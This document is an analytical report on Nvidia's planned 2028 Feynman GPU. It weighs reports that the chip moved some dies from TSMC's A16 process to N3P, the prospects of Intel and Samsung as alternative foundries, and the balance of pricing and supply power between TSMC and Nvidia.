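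Kress's comments on purchases are more relevant to 2028. She said Nvidia's supply commitments extend over several years, with the largest amounts in the first three. Three years from August 2026 would include Feynman's first year on sale. The commitments grew again in November. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts them at $390 billion in its headline, and its summary puts the total owed to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. The smaller figure is presumably the suppliers' part. It must cover far more than TSMC's wafers, including memory, and does not show Nvidia's A16 allocation.

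In Nvidia's results announcement of 17 November, Kress, then also interim chief executive, said that "our roadmap is on track". The statement doesn't name Feynman. Kerravala's (2026) fuller account of that day's call, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, describes a roadmap set through Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028, and reports Kress as saying that supply agreements run to the end of the decade. Kress also mentioned that TSMC's leaders were at Nvidia's offices that week, which is unremarkable for two companies that depend on each other this much.

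Nvidia also raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to about 75%. More supply may explain part of the increase, but higher prices may too.

These statements count against The Technology Express's March claim that Feynman's deliveries might stretch into 2029 or 2030, and nothing from Nvidia since then supports such a delay. They don't show which manufacturing process Feynman will use, because Nvidia's roadmap lists only products and years. Nvidia could have moved half of Feynman's dies to N3P in April and still have been "on track" in November.

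### Three readings of the March report

The March report may describe a forced redesign, in which Nvidia had assigned certain dies to A16, failed to get enough wafers and moved those dies to N3P. It may instead describe an ordinary split design, in which Nvidia always meant to use both processes and someone in the supply chain mistook the N3P part for a retreat. Or Nvidia may have made no change to an all-A16 design, in which case the story was wrong or concerned an option that Nvidia rejected. An observer with access to the evidence would expect to see the following:

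| Evidence | Forced redesign | Ordinary split design | No change, all on A16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's plans before March 2026 | Dies now on N3P assigned to A16 | The same dies already assigned to N3P | All GPU dies assigned to A16 |
| Wafer orders | A16 request cut, N3P order added later | A16 and N3P planned together | No N3P order for the Feynman GPU |
| Engineering work | A second layout for the dies that moved | One layout for each die | One layout for each die |
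| Finished GPU | A16 and N3P, possibly with some arithmetic on N3P | Arithmetic on A16, base or I/O dies on N3P | A16 only |
| Speed and power | Worse than Nvidia's original internal targets | As planned | As planned |
| Launch | Possibly later | No delay from this cause | No delay from this cause |
| Press reports in the meantime | "Feynman uses A16" | "Feynman uses A16" | "Feynman uses A16" |

Almost everything published since March belongs in the last row. The DIGITIMES report would be about equally likely under all three readings, so it does little to show which is right. It would have been stronger evidence if it had said that Feynman was moving to N2P or that every die would be on A16.

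An unchanged launch date is good evidence against the "complete overhaul" that some retellings described, but not against the "tweak" in Malik's account of the cnYES story. For a launch in the second half of 2028, tape-out would probably fall in 2027. That would have given Nvidia at least nine months after the March report to redo the layout of a base die for N3P, and it could have added engineers to avoid a delay.

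An ordinary split design seems the most likely of the three explanations. AMD set a precedent for it, a base die gains little from A16, and Nvidia knew well before March that capacity was scarce. This explanation requires only one mistake by a source or reporter. A forced redesign requires Nvidia to have first assigned base dies to A16, which only press reports suggest.

This judgement is based mainly on plausibility rather than on later reporting. The case for no change is harder to assess. Nvidia might prefer to keep all the GPU dies on one process for its first attempt at stacking them. If so, the Rosa rumour would also make more sense, because it would suggest that Nvidia expected to get the 2-nanometre wafers it needed.

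The first two readings also overlap. Suppose Nvidia's engineers compared an all-A16 Feynman with a split one in 2025 and chose the split because TSMC had warned them about capacity. The shortage would have shaped the chip, but there would have been no finished design to change. A supplier could then truthfully say the decision was forced, even as Nvidia truthfully denied redesigning anything.

Some of this will become clearer when Nvidia names the manufacturing processes for Feynman, or when independent engineers can cut open a finished package and measure the transistors on each die. A GPU made only on A16 would show that the split reported by cnYES was not used in the product. A mixture of A16 and N3P would be consistent with either of the first two readings.

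## Could Nvidia have used Intel or Samsung instead?

In March 2026, neither Intel nor Samsung could realistically have made Feynman's main compute dies in time for 2028. Either might have made some of the smaller dies, and Intel might have packaged part of the output, but packaging at Intel would not have increased the supply of A16 wafers. Nobody has confirmed the claims that Nvidia placed Feynman orders with Intel.

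### What a change of foundry involves

A die that moves from A16 to N3P needs a new layout, but the designer can still work with TSMC's engineers and packaging lines. At another foundry, Nvidia would start from a different process design kit, the confidential set of design rules and transistor models used to lay out a chip. Foundries release these kits in numbered versions, and the early ones are too provisional for a final layout. OnMSFT reported in April 2026 that version 0.5 of the kit for Intel's 14A, the process that follows its current 18A, was available and that version 0.9 was in development. By then, Nvidia's engineers already needed final rules for a 2028 launch.

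Designers also use ready-made circuits, from small logic cells to large blocks that handle links to memory or other chips. Companies such as Synopsys and Cadence license many of these blocks, but each is a physical layout for one process, so its supplier has to redraw and test it for another. Converge Digest describes an Intel event where Synopsys and Cadence discussed their work on blocks and design software for Intel's 18A and 14A processes. Nvidia would have to convert the links it designs in-house.

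Stacking makes it even harder to change foundries. The copper pads on the base die must line up with those on the compute dies above. Intel offers hybrid bonding at a pitch below 5 µm, while TSMC's current pitch is 6 µm. If Intel made Feynman's base die and TSMC made the compute dies, the two competitors would have to agree on the pads, the finish of the bonding surface, and who pays when a bond fails. An I/O die that sits beside the stack is much easier to buy from another foundry.

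The new foundry must then raise its yield. Bao (鲍), in *三星电子2纳米良率接近60%，剑指台积电力争科技巨头订单*, relays a report by the Korean outlet ChosunBiz that the yield of Samsung's 2-nanometre process rose from about 30% in mid-2025 to nearly 60% in September 2026, a period of more than a year. Engineers cannot apply most of what they learn about defects on one company's process to another's.

Suppose Nvidia had decided at the end of March 2026 to move one die to another foundry. With 12 months assumed for the layout and rough industry norms for the other steps, the schedule would have been:

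| Step | Duration | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| New layout and checks | 12 months | March 2027 |
| First trial wafers | 3–5 months | June–August 2027 |
| Tests, corrections and a second round of wafers | 5–8 months | November 2027–April 2028 |
| First volume wafers and packaging | 5–7 months | April–November 2028 |

A 2028 launch was therefore just possible for a small die, if the design kit and licensed blocks were ready and the second round of wafers worked. A compute die of several hundred square millimetres would also have needed mature yields from the first month.

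Money is a smaller obstacle. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimates that designing a new 2-nanometre chip costs about $725 million. This includes architecture and software, which Nvidia could largely reuse, so moving one die should cost less. The full amount is about 0.6% of the $115.8 billion in quarterly revenue that Nvidia reported in November. Experienced engineers are harder to find, because Nvidia releases a new platform every year and the same people would have to work on the next one.

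### How Nvidia divided its chips in 2020

Nvidia has split a generation between two foundries before. In 2020, TSMC made the data-centre chip of the Ampere generation on a 7-nanometre process, and Samsung made the GeForce consumer chips on an 8-nanometre process. According to Nvidia's white papers, the data-centre chip has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 mm², and the largest consumer chip has 28.3 billion on 628 mm². The densities are about 66 million transistors per mm² for the TSMC chip and 45 million for the Samsung chip. Some of the difference comes from the chips' different circuits, but Nvidia clearly kept the denser process for the more expensive product.

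The two chips shared an architecture, but Nvidia assigned each product to one foundry instead of making the same die at both, so it paid for only one layout per chip. This also meant that a problem at Samsung could not disrupt the data-centre business. In 2022 Nvidia moved its GeForce chips back to TSMC.

A similar division in 2028 would keep Feynman's GPU at TSMC and move something else to another manufacturer. TrendForce's *EMIB Challenges Test Intel amid Buzz of NVIDIA Considering 14A/18A* (2026) relays a claim by the hardware site Wccftech that Nvidia might have Intel make its next gaming GPUs. That would save no A16 wafers, but it could free capacity on TSMC's older processes. These could include N3P, which a split Feynman would need, if Nvidia would otherwise have used it for gaming GPUs.

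### Intel's processes in late 2026

Intel's 18A is technically the closest alternative to A16. Like A16, it has nanosheet transistors and back-side power, and Intel was mass-producing it at Fab 52 in Arizona before TSMC started A16. An improved version, 18A-P, entered risk production in June 2026, the stage when Intel makes small batches to prove the process. According to TechPowerUp's *Intel Lands an Unnamed External Customer for Its 18A-P Node*, Intel claims that 18A-P is 9% faster than 18A at the same power, or uses 18% less power at the same speed. They share design rules, so a customer who started on 18A could switch to 18A-P without much rework.

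Intel had few outside customers for these processes until recently. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) quotes chief executive Lip-Bu Tan as saying on 18 November that Intel had "just signed the first customer" for 18A. Intel's technology chief later specified that the process was 18A-P. Intel has not disclosed the customer's name, the volume or when production will start. The customer may not be the first, since the Japanese chip designer Socionext said in August that it would use 18A-P. But Socionext may have agreed only to develop chips on the process and not yet ordered production.

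The analyst Ben Bajarin, quoted by Kuai Keji, guessed that the customer was Nvidia, Apple or one of the large cloud companies. He noted that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all struggle to get enough CPU capacity from TSMC. Because he named so many candidates, his guess is weak evidence that the customer was Nvidia.

#### What a 70% yield means

*Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026) puts the yield of 18A at 70%. TechPowerUp attributes the number to people who heard Tan speak and calls it unconfirmed. *Intel Foundry Snags AMD, NVIDIA, and OpenAI as Design Wins* (Mujtaba, 2026) cites a higher estimate from July, when the investment bank KeyBanc put the yield at 85%, up from 65% a quarter earlier. Yield is unlikely to fall by 15 percentage points while a factory gains experience. The two estimates may be for different chips or differ in how partly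 faulty dies are counted, or KeyBanc's may be wrong.

Neither number shows how a Feynman die would fare, because yield falls with die size. TechPowerUp's *Intel 18A Yields Are Actually Okay, And The Math Checks Out* uses Nvidia's 814 mm² H100 as an example. If each reported yield referred to a die of 100 mm², the textbook yield model would give:

| Process and reported yield | 400 mm² die | 800 mm² die |
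|---|---|---|
| Intel 18A, 70% | 24% | 6% |
| Intel 18A, 85% | 52% | 27% |
| Samsung 2-nanometre, 60% | 13% | 2% |
| TSMC N2, 90% (KeyBanc) | 66% | 43% |

The 100 mm² die size is an assumption, and the companies' test dies probably differ in size. Real yields would be higher, because Nvidia could still use many partly faulty dies. Still, a 20-point yield gap between two processes on small dies can become a sevenfold difference on a very large one. With a 70% yield, 18A could therefore work well for laptop processors but be a poor choice for Feynman's compute dies.

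#### 14A and capacity

Intel plans risk production of 14A in 2028 and volume production in 2029, according to Mujtaba's July article. That is too late for the first Feynman chips.

Intel's capacity is also uncertain. In January, TrendForce relayed doubts that Intel could offer outside customers enough advanced capacity by 2028. Intel has since raised its spending plans, and customers have started to compete for its future output. On 4 December, Shilov (2026) reported in *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals* that some were considering buying Intel shares or paying in advance to secure capacity.

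### Packaging at Intel

Intel has made faster progress in packaging. Its Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB) joins neighbouring dies through small pieces of silicon set into the package's base, so it doesn't need the large interposer that TSMC's CoWoS uses. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections that carry power up through the package.

In January, power delivery was a strong objection to using EMIB for Feynman. Tom's Hardware, as relayed by TrendForce, expected the chips to draw 5–6 kilowatts, well above heise's lower bound of 2 kilowatts. At 1 volt, 5 kilowatts requires 5,000 amperes. If power enters the package at 1.8 volts and regulators inside lower the voltage, the incoming current drops to about 2,800 amperes, and the heat lost in the same wires falls by 69%. Tom's Hardware wrote that TSMC could build such regulators into its interposers, but that with EMIB they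 could only be placed next to the dies, which would not be enough at this power. Intel's stacking technology, Foveros, could deliver the power, but Nvidia would probably have to redesign the GPU to use it.

Intel maintains that it can supply such chips. Club386's *Intel believes 5,000W GPUs are feasible using integrated voltage regulators* describes Intel's plan to build regulators into a version of Foveros by 2027, and Intel (2026) presented its regulators and back-side power to AI chip designers in an August white paper. These are a supplier's plans, and they do not remove the need for a redesign.

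Customers have nonetheless begun to commit to EMIB. Shilov (2026), in *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction*, reported in July that Google had chosen EMIB-T over a version of CoWoS for a future TPU. On 18 November, Microsoft became the first company to commit publicly. TechPowerUp's *Microsoft to Use Intel's EMIB Advanced Packaging Technology* says that Intel will package the next generations of Microsoft's in-house AI accelerators and CPUs for Azure. Park (박), in *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보* (2026), notes that this deal is separate from the 18A-P contract.

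In early December, Intel said it had started making the first batches of an AI package measuring about 120 by 120 mm. It had also validated high-bandwidth memory from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron for packages of this class, according to GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026). Nvidia would need that compatibility to send any Feynman packages to Intel. Intel still has to show that it can make such packages in large numbers. Mujtaba's July article gives a rumoured EMIB-T yield of 98%, compared with 90% for EMIB three months earlier. Each failed package can waste a full set of dies and memory, so a yield of 98% instead of 90% could cut the loss from one set in ten to one in fifty.

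### Did Intel win part of Feynman?

Nvidia's relationship with Intel began well before the March report. In March 2025, Reuters sources said that Nvidia and Broadcom were running test chips on Intel's 18A process, according to *NVIDIA and Broadcom Testing Intel 18A Node for Chip Production* (AleksandarK). Such tests are cheap and don't commit a company to anything. *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others* (James, 2026) reports that the US government paid for some of them through RAMP-C, a defence programme that ended in July 2026.

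In September 2025 Nvidia announced a $5 billion investment in Intel. The deal covers joint products that combine Intel's x86 processors with Nvidia technology, and Gülen (2025) stresses in *Why NVIDIA is skipping Intel 18A for its next generation AI chips* that it does not cover manufacturing. In December, Reuters cited two unnamed people who said that Nvidia had recently tested 18A and "stopped moving forward". This claim was one sentence in a longer article about Tan and President Trump, and that sentence gave no reason for the halt. Intel replied that 18A was "progressing well", according to a Bloomberg story carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025).

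The Feynman reports started a month later:

| Date in 2026 | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| January | Intel makes part of the I/O die on 18A or 14A and does up to 25% of the packaging; GPU die stays at TSMC | DIGITIMES, citing supply-chain sources |
| February | Nvidia uses Intel's packaging and evaluates 14A for parts of Feynman | DIGITIMES, relayed again |
| April | The January claims | DIGITIMES, relayed again |
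| Mid-July | Nvidia is among six rumoured design wins for Intel | KeyBanc |
| 23 July | Nvidia is Intel's unnamed customer, for Feynman | An anonymous account on X |

The first three rows probably come from one source. HotHardware's *Intel Reportedly Wins Slice Of NVIDIA's 2028 GPU Chip Packaging* covered the January report and gave politics and the appearance of diversification, rather than better technology, as the motive. *Apple and Nvidia looking at partial production shift to Intel* (van Gerven, 2026) summarised DIGITIMES as describing "non-core, low-volume orders". PC Gamer's *Rumours suggest Nvidia's next-next gen Feynman AI GPUs will use Intel Foundry* (2026) repeated the claims in April and stated that the I/O die would "partially utilise" Intel's process. If this means Intel and TSMC would each make some copies of the same die, Nvidia would have to lay it out separately for each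 company's process. It would make more sense for Intel to make one of several I/O dies.

The July rumour has the weakest basis. After Intel announced higher capital spending, an X user called "bubble boi" wrote that the customer behind it was Nvidia, for Feynman, and that the source was "bulletproof". The posts Mujtaba quotes do not mention wafers, packaging or quantities. The headline's "Packaging & Wafer Deal" seems to combine the posts with Intel's statement that it would spend on both. Intel attributed the spending to confidence in customers across all its businesses, which include its own processors. Tan has said that Intel won't announce customers unless they want it to, so its silence isn't evidence either way.

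Tan's November statement is a better test. If 18A got its first outside customer only in November, Nvidia had not signed an 18A production contract for Feynman by July, unless Tan was leaving out earlier deals. Nvidia could be the November customer, or it could have agreed only to packaging. KeyBanc's "design wins" may mean that companies had chosen an Intel process but not yet signed a contract.

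In January, two months before the Taiwanese reports, DIGITIMES described a Feynman with its GPU die at TSMC and at least part of its I/O on another process. If the report was accurate, Nvidia had planned to mix processes before March, and cnYES may have described a later version of the same plan. It would also mean that Nvidia was looking for ways to use less of TSMC's capacity by the start of 2026.

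### Samsung's position

Samsung has more experience than Intel in making chips for outside customers, including Nvidia, but its newest process has a poor reputation. The first product on its 2-nanometre process, the Exynos 2600 phone processor, used more power than Qualcomm's competing chip in some tests, according to Bao. Samsung planned to start mass production of an improved version, SF2P, in 2026, with 12% more performance, 25% lower power use and 8% less area.

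Samsung still has few large foundry orders. In the second quarter of 2026 it had 5.9% of the foundry market, while TSMC had 72.5%. *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*, from Tom's Hardware, puts Samsung's deal with Tesla at $16.5 billion. Liang (2026), in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, expects the yield at Samsung's new factory in Taylor, Texas, to decide whether Broadcom and others also place orders. In October Samsung won a 2-nanometre order from the Taiwanese design company Faraday. Chen (2026), in *Samsung secures Faraday 2nm ASIC order, broadening AI and HPC footprint*, describes the order as a step from phone chips into cloud AI chips. By December Amazon and Google were reportedly considering Samsung too (Lee, 2026, *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*).

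Nvidia's main current project at Samsung is the LP30, the chip for which Huang thanked the company in his March keynote. The LP30 is based on technology that Nvidia licensed in December 2025 from the start-up Groq. Groq had already chosen Samsung as its manufacturer, so the LP30 does not show that Nvidia can move a GPU there. The LP30's successor, the LP40, belongs to the Feynman platform, so Samsung may well make part of that platform without taking any work from TSMC.

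Samsung also has less spare capacity than it used to. *Samsung Foundry nears full utilization, but 2nm yields remain a hurdle* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that Samsung's factories could be close to full in the second half of the year.

### How credible was each use of a second foundry?

| Use | March 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main compute dies | Not credible for 2028 | Not credible for Feynman's launch, possible for a later generation |
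| I/O or other lesser dies | Possible on 18A if work had already begun | More credible, but unconfirmed |
| Packaging | Doubtful | Credible for part of the output, if Nvidia solves the power problem |
| Threat in negotiations | Weak | Somewhat stronger, mainly for packaging and for capacity after 2028 |

The first row has changed least because Feynman has moved closer to production while the other foundries have improved. Tape-out is probably due in 2027, so switching the compute dies to another foundry now would delay the product by a year or more. For the generation after Feynman, Nvidia could realistically compare Intel's 14A with TSMC's processes, since 14A's final design rules should arrive in time.

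Moving less important dies or packaging away from TSMC is more promising, but these would relieve different shortages. Making an I/O die at Intel would probably save N3P wafers rather than A16 wafers, because I/O circuits gain so little from A16 that Nvidia would be unlikely to use it for that die. Packaging at Intel would save CoWoS capacity, but Nvidia would still need TSMC to make all of its compute dies.

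Threatening to move to Intel or Samsung would have given Nvidia little leverage in 2026, because TSMC had more orders than wafers and could sell any that Nvidia gave up to other customers. Bao reports that TSMC refuses discounts on 2-nanometre wafers even to its largest customers. According to rumours from 2020, Nvidia used Samsung's lower prices to press TSMC for a discount, and TSMC declined. The Reuters report that Nvidia had stopped testing Intel's 18A process would have further weakened a threat in early 2026.

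Nvidia and Intel can both still benefit if Nvidia appears to have an alternative to TSMC, so both have a reason to welcome stories about Feynman work at Intel, whether or not a contract exists. Intel's shares fell about 2% in premarket trading the day after the Reuters report. Microsoft's public commitment puts more pressure on TSMC than such stories do, because it shows that a large customer will send packaging work elsewhere. To make a similar threat over wafers, Nvidia would have to reserve capacity at Intel or Samsung years ahead, and pay for it even if TSMC later offered enough capacity.

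## How much power does TSMC have over Nvidia?

TSMC can refuse Nvidia a discount because other customers would take the wafers. Its power over a customer can take three forms: setting the price of wafers, deciding who gets them, and limiting what the customer can design. The evidence is strongest for the second. TSMC appears to charge AI companies far less than they would be willing to pay, and it influences their designs mainly through limited supply.

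### Prices and margins

TSMC has more power over Nvidia than its 72.5% share of the foundry market suggests, because that market includes many older chips that several foundries can make. Nvidia has no other realistic supplier for Feynman's main compute dies.

Press reports of repeated price increases in 2026 and 2027 all depend on unnamed sources, because TSMC does not publish its prices.

TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making its products, rose from 62.3% in the last quarter of 2025 to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, then slipped to 66.4% in the third. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the fall to growing shipments of 2-nanometre chips, which earn less while the process is new. All three figures are well above the long-term target of 56% or more that TSMC repeated in April.

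TSMC's high margins are weaker evidence of pricing power than they look. In April and July, management credited the margin increases mainly to cost savings and fuller factories, and did not mention higher prices. However, the factories are fuller partly because of the shortage.

Nvidia's margins are higher still. The table compares TSMC's third quarter with Nvidia's quarter to 25 October, which overlaps with most of it:

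| | TSMC | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $46.7 billion | $115.8 billion |
| Gross margin | 66.4% | 74.8% |
| Gross profit | $31.0 billion | $86.6 billion |
| Operating profit | $27.4 billion | $77.5 billion |

If TSMC could dictate prices to Nvidia, we would expect it to get more of this profit. We can roughly estimate how far TSMC could raise its prices. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply about 6.4 Rubin GPUs per wafer. At $30,000 per GPU, the low end of Jason's range for Blackwell, one wafer yields $192,000 in sales. At Nvidia's overall gross margin, about $144,000 of that is gross profit, after Nvidia has paid for the wafer, memory and other direct costs. If the wafer cost $30,000, Nvidia could pay up to $174,000 for it and still cover its direct costs. The limit would be much higher with the 19.5 packages per wafer in the earlier example.

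In the standard model of bargaining, each side gets what it could earn without a deal, plus half the gain from making one. Suppose TSMC could sell the same wafer to someone else for $30,000 and Nvidia had no other supplier. The gain from a deal would be $144,000, and the price would be $30,000 plus half of that, or $102,000, which is more than three times the reported price.

The model describes a single deal, but TSMC and Nvidia negotiate every year. If TSMC tripled its price, Nvidia would have a strong reason to pay for capacity at Intel or Samsung. Asked about pricing on TSMC's July call, chief executive C.C. Wei said that TSMC does not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers could not survive that. A phone maker probably couldn't, but on the figures above Nvidia could, since five times $30,000 is $150,000.

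TSMC negotiates with each customer separately, so it could charge AI companies more than phone makers. The reported surcharge of 10–15% for extra AI-chip capacity in 2027 would do this to a small extent.

Memory manufacturers have been less restrained. Wei joked in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin. Nvidia now expects its margin to fall to 71–72% in the quarter ending in January, on revenue of about $130 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). At the middle of that range, Nvidia's costs would be about $4.3 billion higher than at its current margin. If a third of its costs went to TSMC, TSMC would have to raise prices by almost 40% in one quarter to account for this, far more than anyone has reported. Memory costs and the expense of starting up a new product are more likely causes.

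Nvidia can also pass some of these costs on. According to Shilov, rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028. If so, cloud companies would pay part of any TSMC price increase.

### Who gets the wafers?

Chiam and colleagues call TSMC the "kingmaker" among customers competing for 3-nanometre wafers. They say AI companies are getting clear priority over makers of consumer electronics. AI chips sell for more because they have larger dies and more complex packages, and they account for most of TSMC's recent growth.

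TSMC rejects this description. Wei said in April that "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers". Both accounts could be true. TSMC might, for example, give wafers first to the customers who commit earliest and for the longest time. Such a rule would favour Nvidia even if TSMC had no preference for it, but TSMC would still have chosen the rule. TSMC also influences how many CPUs and accelerators the industry gets by trying to balance their supply.

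These decisions have mostly favoured Nvidia. If AI's share of 3-nanometre output rises in 2027 as steeply as Chiam and colleagues forecast, phone and PC makers will bear most of the shortage. It is less clear how Nvidia fares against other AI companies, because neither Nvidia nor TSMC publishes how much capacity Nvidia gets.

Those rivals include some of Nvidia's largest customers. Google and Amazon, for example, buy its accelerators as well as designing their own. In January, Wei said that cloud companies were asking TSMC directly for capacity, according to TSMC's transcript (2026). TSMC can therefore gauge demand without relying on Nvidia's forecasts, and it has other buyers for the same wafers. On the July call, an analyst from Arete Research suggested that TSMC was becoming more dependent on its five largest customers than ever. Wei was not worried, partly because many new companies were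 entering the AI business.

### Can TSMC shape a customer's design?

The March report about Feynman would be the clearest example of a foundry's capacity changing an AI chip, but neither company has confirmed it. Phone chips provide better evidence. Chiam and colleagues say that customers who can't get enough 3-nanometre wafers may have to keep selling existing products for longer or move directly to 2 nanometres, and that the shortage is speeding up phone makers' move to the newer process. The shortage put pressure on these customers without TSMC needing to tell them to change a design, and a split Feynman would result from the same kind of pressure.

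The reason for the wafer shortage determines how much of that pressure comes from a decision by TSMC. If TSMC had installed too little equipment to process the back of A16 wafers, it could not have made more of them in 2026 by changing which customers it supplied. But if Apple or AMD had received time on shared machines that Nvidia also wanted, TSMC would have chosen to supply them instead of Nvidia.

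Nvidia probably influences TSMC's processes too. In January, Wei described A16 as best suited to high-performance products with complex signal routes and dense power delivery, which fits a large GPU well. If the 2025 reports were right, Nvidia was testing A16 with TSMC while it was still TSMC's only customer for the process. Early access lets a designer report problems while the foundry can still fix them, but it also exposes the designer to the process's first defects. TSMC plans to offer back-side power again in 2029 with A12, a version of its A14 process, presumably because it expects large orders from companies like Nvidia.

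### The October call and Terafab

Chen (2026), in the DIGITIMES article *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, cites supply-chain sources who thought TSMC asserted its bargaining power more explicitly in its October earnings call than before. They attributed that power to its lead in process technology and the scale of its manufacturing. The sources are unnamed, and some may sell to TSMC and negotiate with it themselves. Their interpretation is consistent with the call's transcript, though, in which Wei said that TSMC did not intend to leave business for others.

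The most concrete example concerned Terafab, Elon Musk's plan to build a chip factory. Musk's company Tesla buys from TSMC and has also placed a large order with Samsung. According to Zhang (张), Wei confirmed in October that TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity. When an analyst asked whether TSMC would own and operate such a factory, Wei said various arrangements were possible but TSMC had to operate it. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk* places the project in Texas, where TSMC is also assessing sites of its own.

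TSMC was therefore willing to let someone else own the factory but insisted on running it. If Musk's companies paid for the building and equipment, they would carry much of the financial risk, while TSMC would keep control of its process and possibly of the output, terms few suppliers could ask for. But TSMC's manufacturing methods are its main asset, and it would be reluctant to hand them to a potential competitor whatever its bargaining position. TSMC also stated this condition during negotiations, and the companies had not announced an agreement.

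Terafab also shows a drawback of TSMC's strong position, since a customer worried about its supply may try to build a factory itself. Wei responds to such plans by saying there are "no shortcuts". The time it takes to build a factory and bring it to full output protects TSMC for several years but not indefinitely.

### How much does TSMC need Nvidia?

Nvidia is widely described as TSMC's largest customer, but its exact share of TSMC's revenue is uncertain. TSMC said that AI accelerators for all customers made up a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue. That figure includes chips for Nvidia's rivals and excludes the CPUs, networking chips and gaming GPUs that Nvidia also buys.

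Nvidia's costs give another rough estimate of its share of TSMC's revenue. At a gross margin of 74.8%, Nvidia spent about $29.2 billion making the products it sold in the October quarter. That equals 62% of TSMC's quarterly revenue, but much of it went to memory manufacturers and server assemblers instead. If a wafer costs $30,000 and a GPU sells for $30,000, wafers make up between a fifth and three fifths of Nvidia's costs, depending on whether a wafer supplies 19.5 GPUs or 6.4. Nvidia would then account for about 13–39% of TSMC's revenue, or 21% if wafers are a third of its costs.

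TSMC would find it hard to replace a customer as large as Nvidia in normal times. During a shortage, it could sell most of Nvidia's wafers to other customers, as long as their chips were ready for production. Nvidia's size gives it more influence over decisions about future factories, because TSMC would probably build fewer without Nvidia's orders.

Nvidia uses that influence partly through its purchase commitments, which rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter to July 2026, and to $390 billion by October. The October total would cover more than three years of production costs at that quarter's rate of spending. But chief financial officer Colette Kress, quoted by Jon Peddie Research, said the first increase was "primarily for memory procurement". The total is therefore evidence of Nvidia's financial strength, but only indirectly of its position at TSMC.

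In October 2026 Nvidia also made deals with six other suppliers. The deals are worth billions of dollars, according to *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026), and cover packaging, testing, optical parts and substrates (the boards on which packaged chips sit). The new supply should arrive from 2027 through 2028, in time for Feynman. The suppliers appear to include the packaging company Amkor and the substrate makers Ibiden and Unimicron.

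These deals could make Nvidia less dependent on TSMC's packaging lines and prevent a shortage of cheaper parts from holding up finished dies, but they don't provide any more A16 wafers. They show what Nvidia can do when a supplier needs money to expand. TSMC needs Nvidia's money much less, because it held $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September. It would value an advance payment from Nvidia mainly as protection against empty factories.

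### The hold-up problem

TSMC and Nvidia each have to spend heavily on things that are worth much less without the other. This creates what economists call the hold-up problem. Whoever invests first can't easily recover the investment, so the other side can demand better terms. Each may foresee this and invest less than would be best for both.

Until layout of an A16 die begins, Nvidia can still choose another process if TSMC asks too much. Once the layout is finished, moving the die to another foundry could delay the product by a year or more. The engineering would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but the delay is the greater financial risk. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first full quarter on sale. If Feynman started equally well, a three-month delay could postpone about $20 billion in sales, although Nvidia would make up for some of that with older products. TSMC could exploit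 this risk by raising its price after tape-out.

TSMC takes a similar risk when it builds a factory. Suppose each A16 wafer sells for $30,000, materials, labour and power cost $6,000 per wafer, and the factory and equipment cost $8,000 per wafer at full capacity. TSMC needs at least $14,000 per wafer to recover its investment, but once the factory exists, any price above $6,000 is better than leaving it idle. If Nvidia were the only company that could use the factory, it could wait until the equipment was in place and then demand a price well below $14,000.

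In practice, TSMC is better protected than Nvidia, because most of its A16 equipment can also make N2 wafers for other customers, while Nvidia's layout works only on A16. For now, though, TSMC might have no other use for the equipment that processes the back of the wafer. That could lead TSMC to install it cautiously, which might have contributed to the reported A16 shortage.

Long-term contracts reduce the problem but can't remove it, since nobody can specify in 2025 how many good dies a new process will yield in 2028. Reputation also helps, because a foundry that raised one customer's price after tape-out would frighten the others, who have to commit their own designs years in advance. Wei told analysts in July that TSMC was "very trustable". TSMC says that customers now start working with it at least two to three years before production, and the longer this period gets, the more TSMC has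 to lose by exploiting a customer.

### Who loses if AI demand falls?

If demand for AI chips drops after TSMC has built the factories, TSMC will be left with them. At least part of its capital spending in 2026 will go into plants that produce little before 2028. Its high margins would absorb much of the impact. If two thirds of its production costs were fixed, a 30% fall in sales would reduce its gross margin from 66% to about 56%, the bottom of its long-term target, and a 50% fall would reduce it to about 43%. The margin would fall further once the new factories had added to its fixed costs.

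Nvidia would still have to honour its commitments, although contracts of this kind may allow some orders to be postponed. Nvidia's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary* divides the supply and capacity commitments that existed on 26 July 2026 by fiscal year:

| Nvidia's fiscal year | Amount due |
|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | $92 billion |
| 2028 | $87 billion |
| 2029 | $88 billion |
| 2030 | $6 billion |
| 2031 | $5 billion |
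| 2032 and later | $1 billion |

Fiscal 2029 runs from about February 2028 to January 2029, so it includes Feynman's planned launch. After that, Nvidia has almost no commitments. The later increase to $390 billion may have changed this, and Kress said in November that supply agreements ran to the end of the decade. But on the July figures, a downturn in 2027 or 2028 would hurt Nvidia most, because it would owe its suppliers tens of billions of dollars for parts it might not be able to sell. If the downturn came in 2030, Nvidia would owe little and TSMC would suffer more, since it would still need orders for its large factories.

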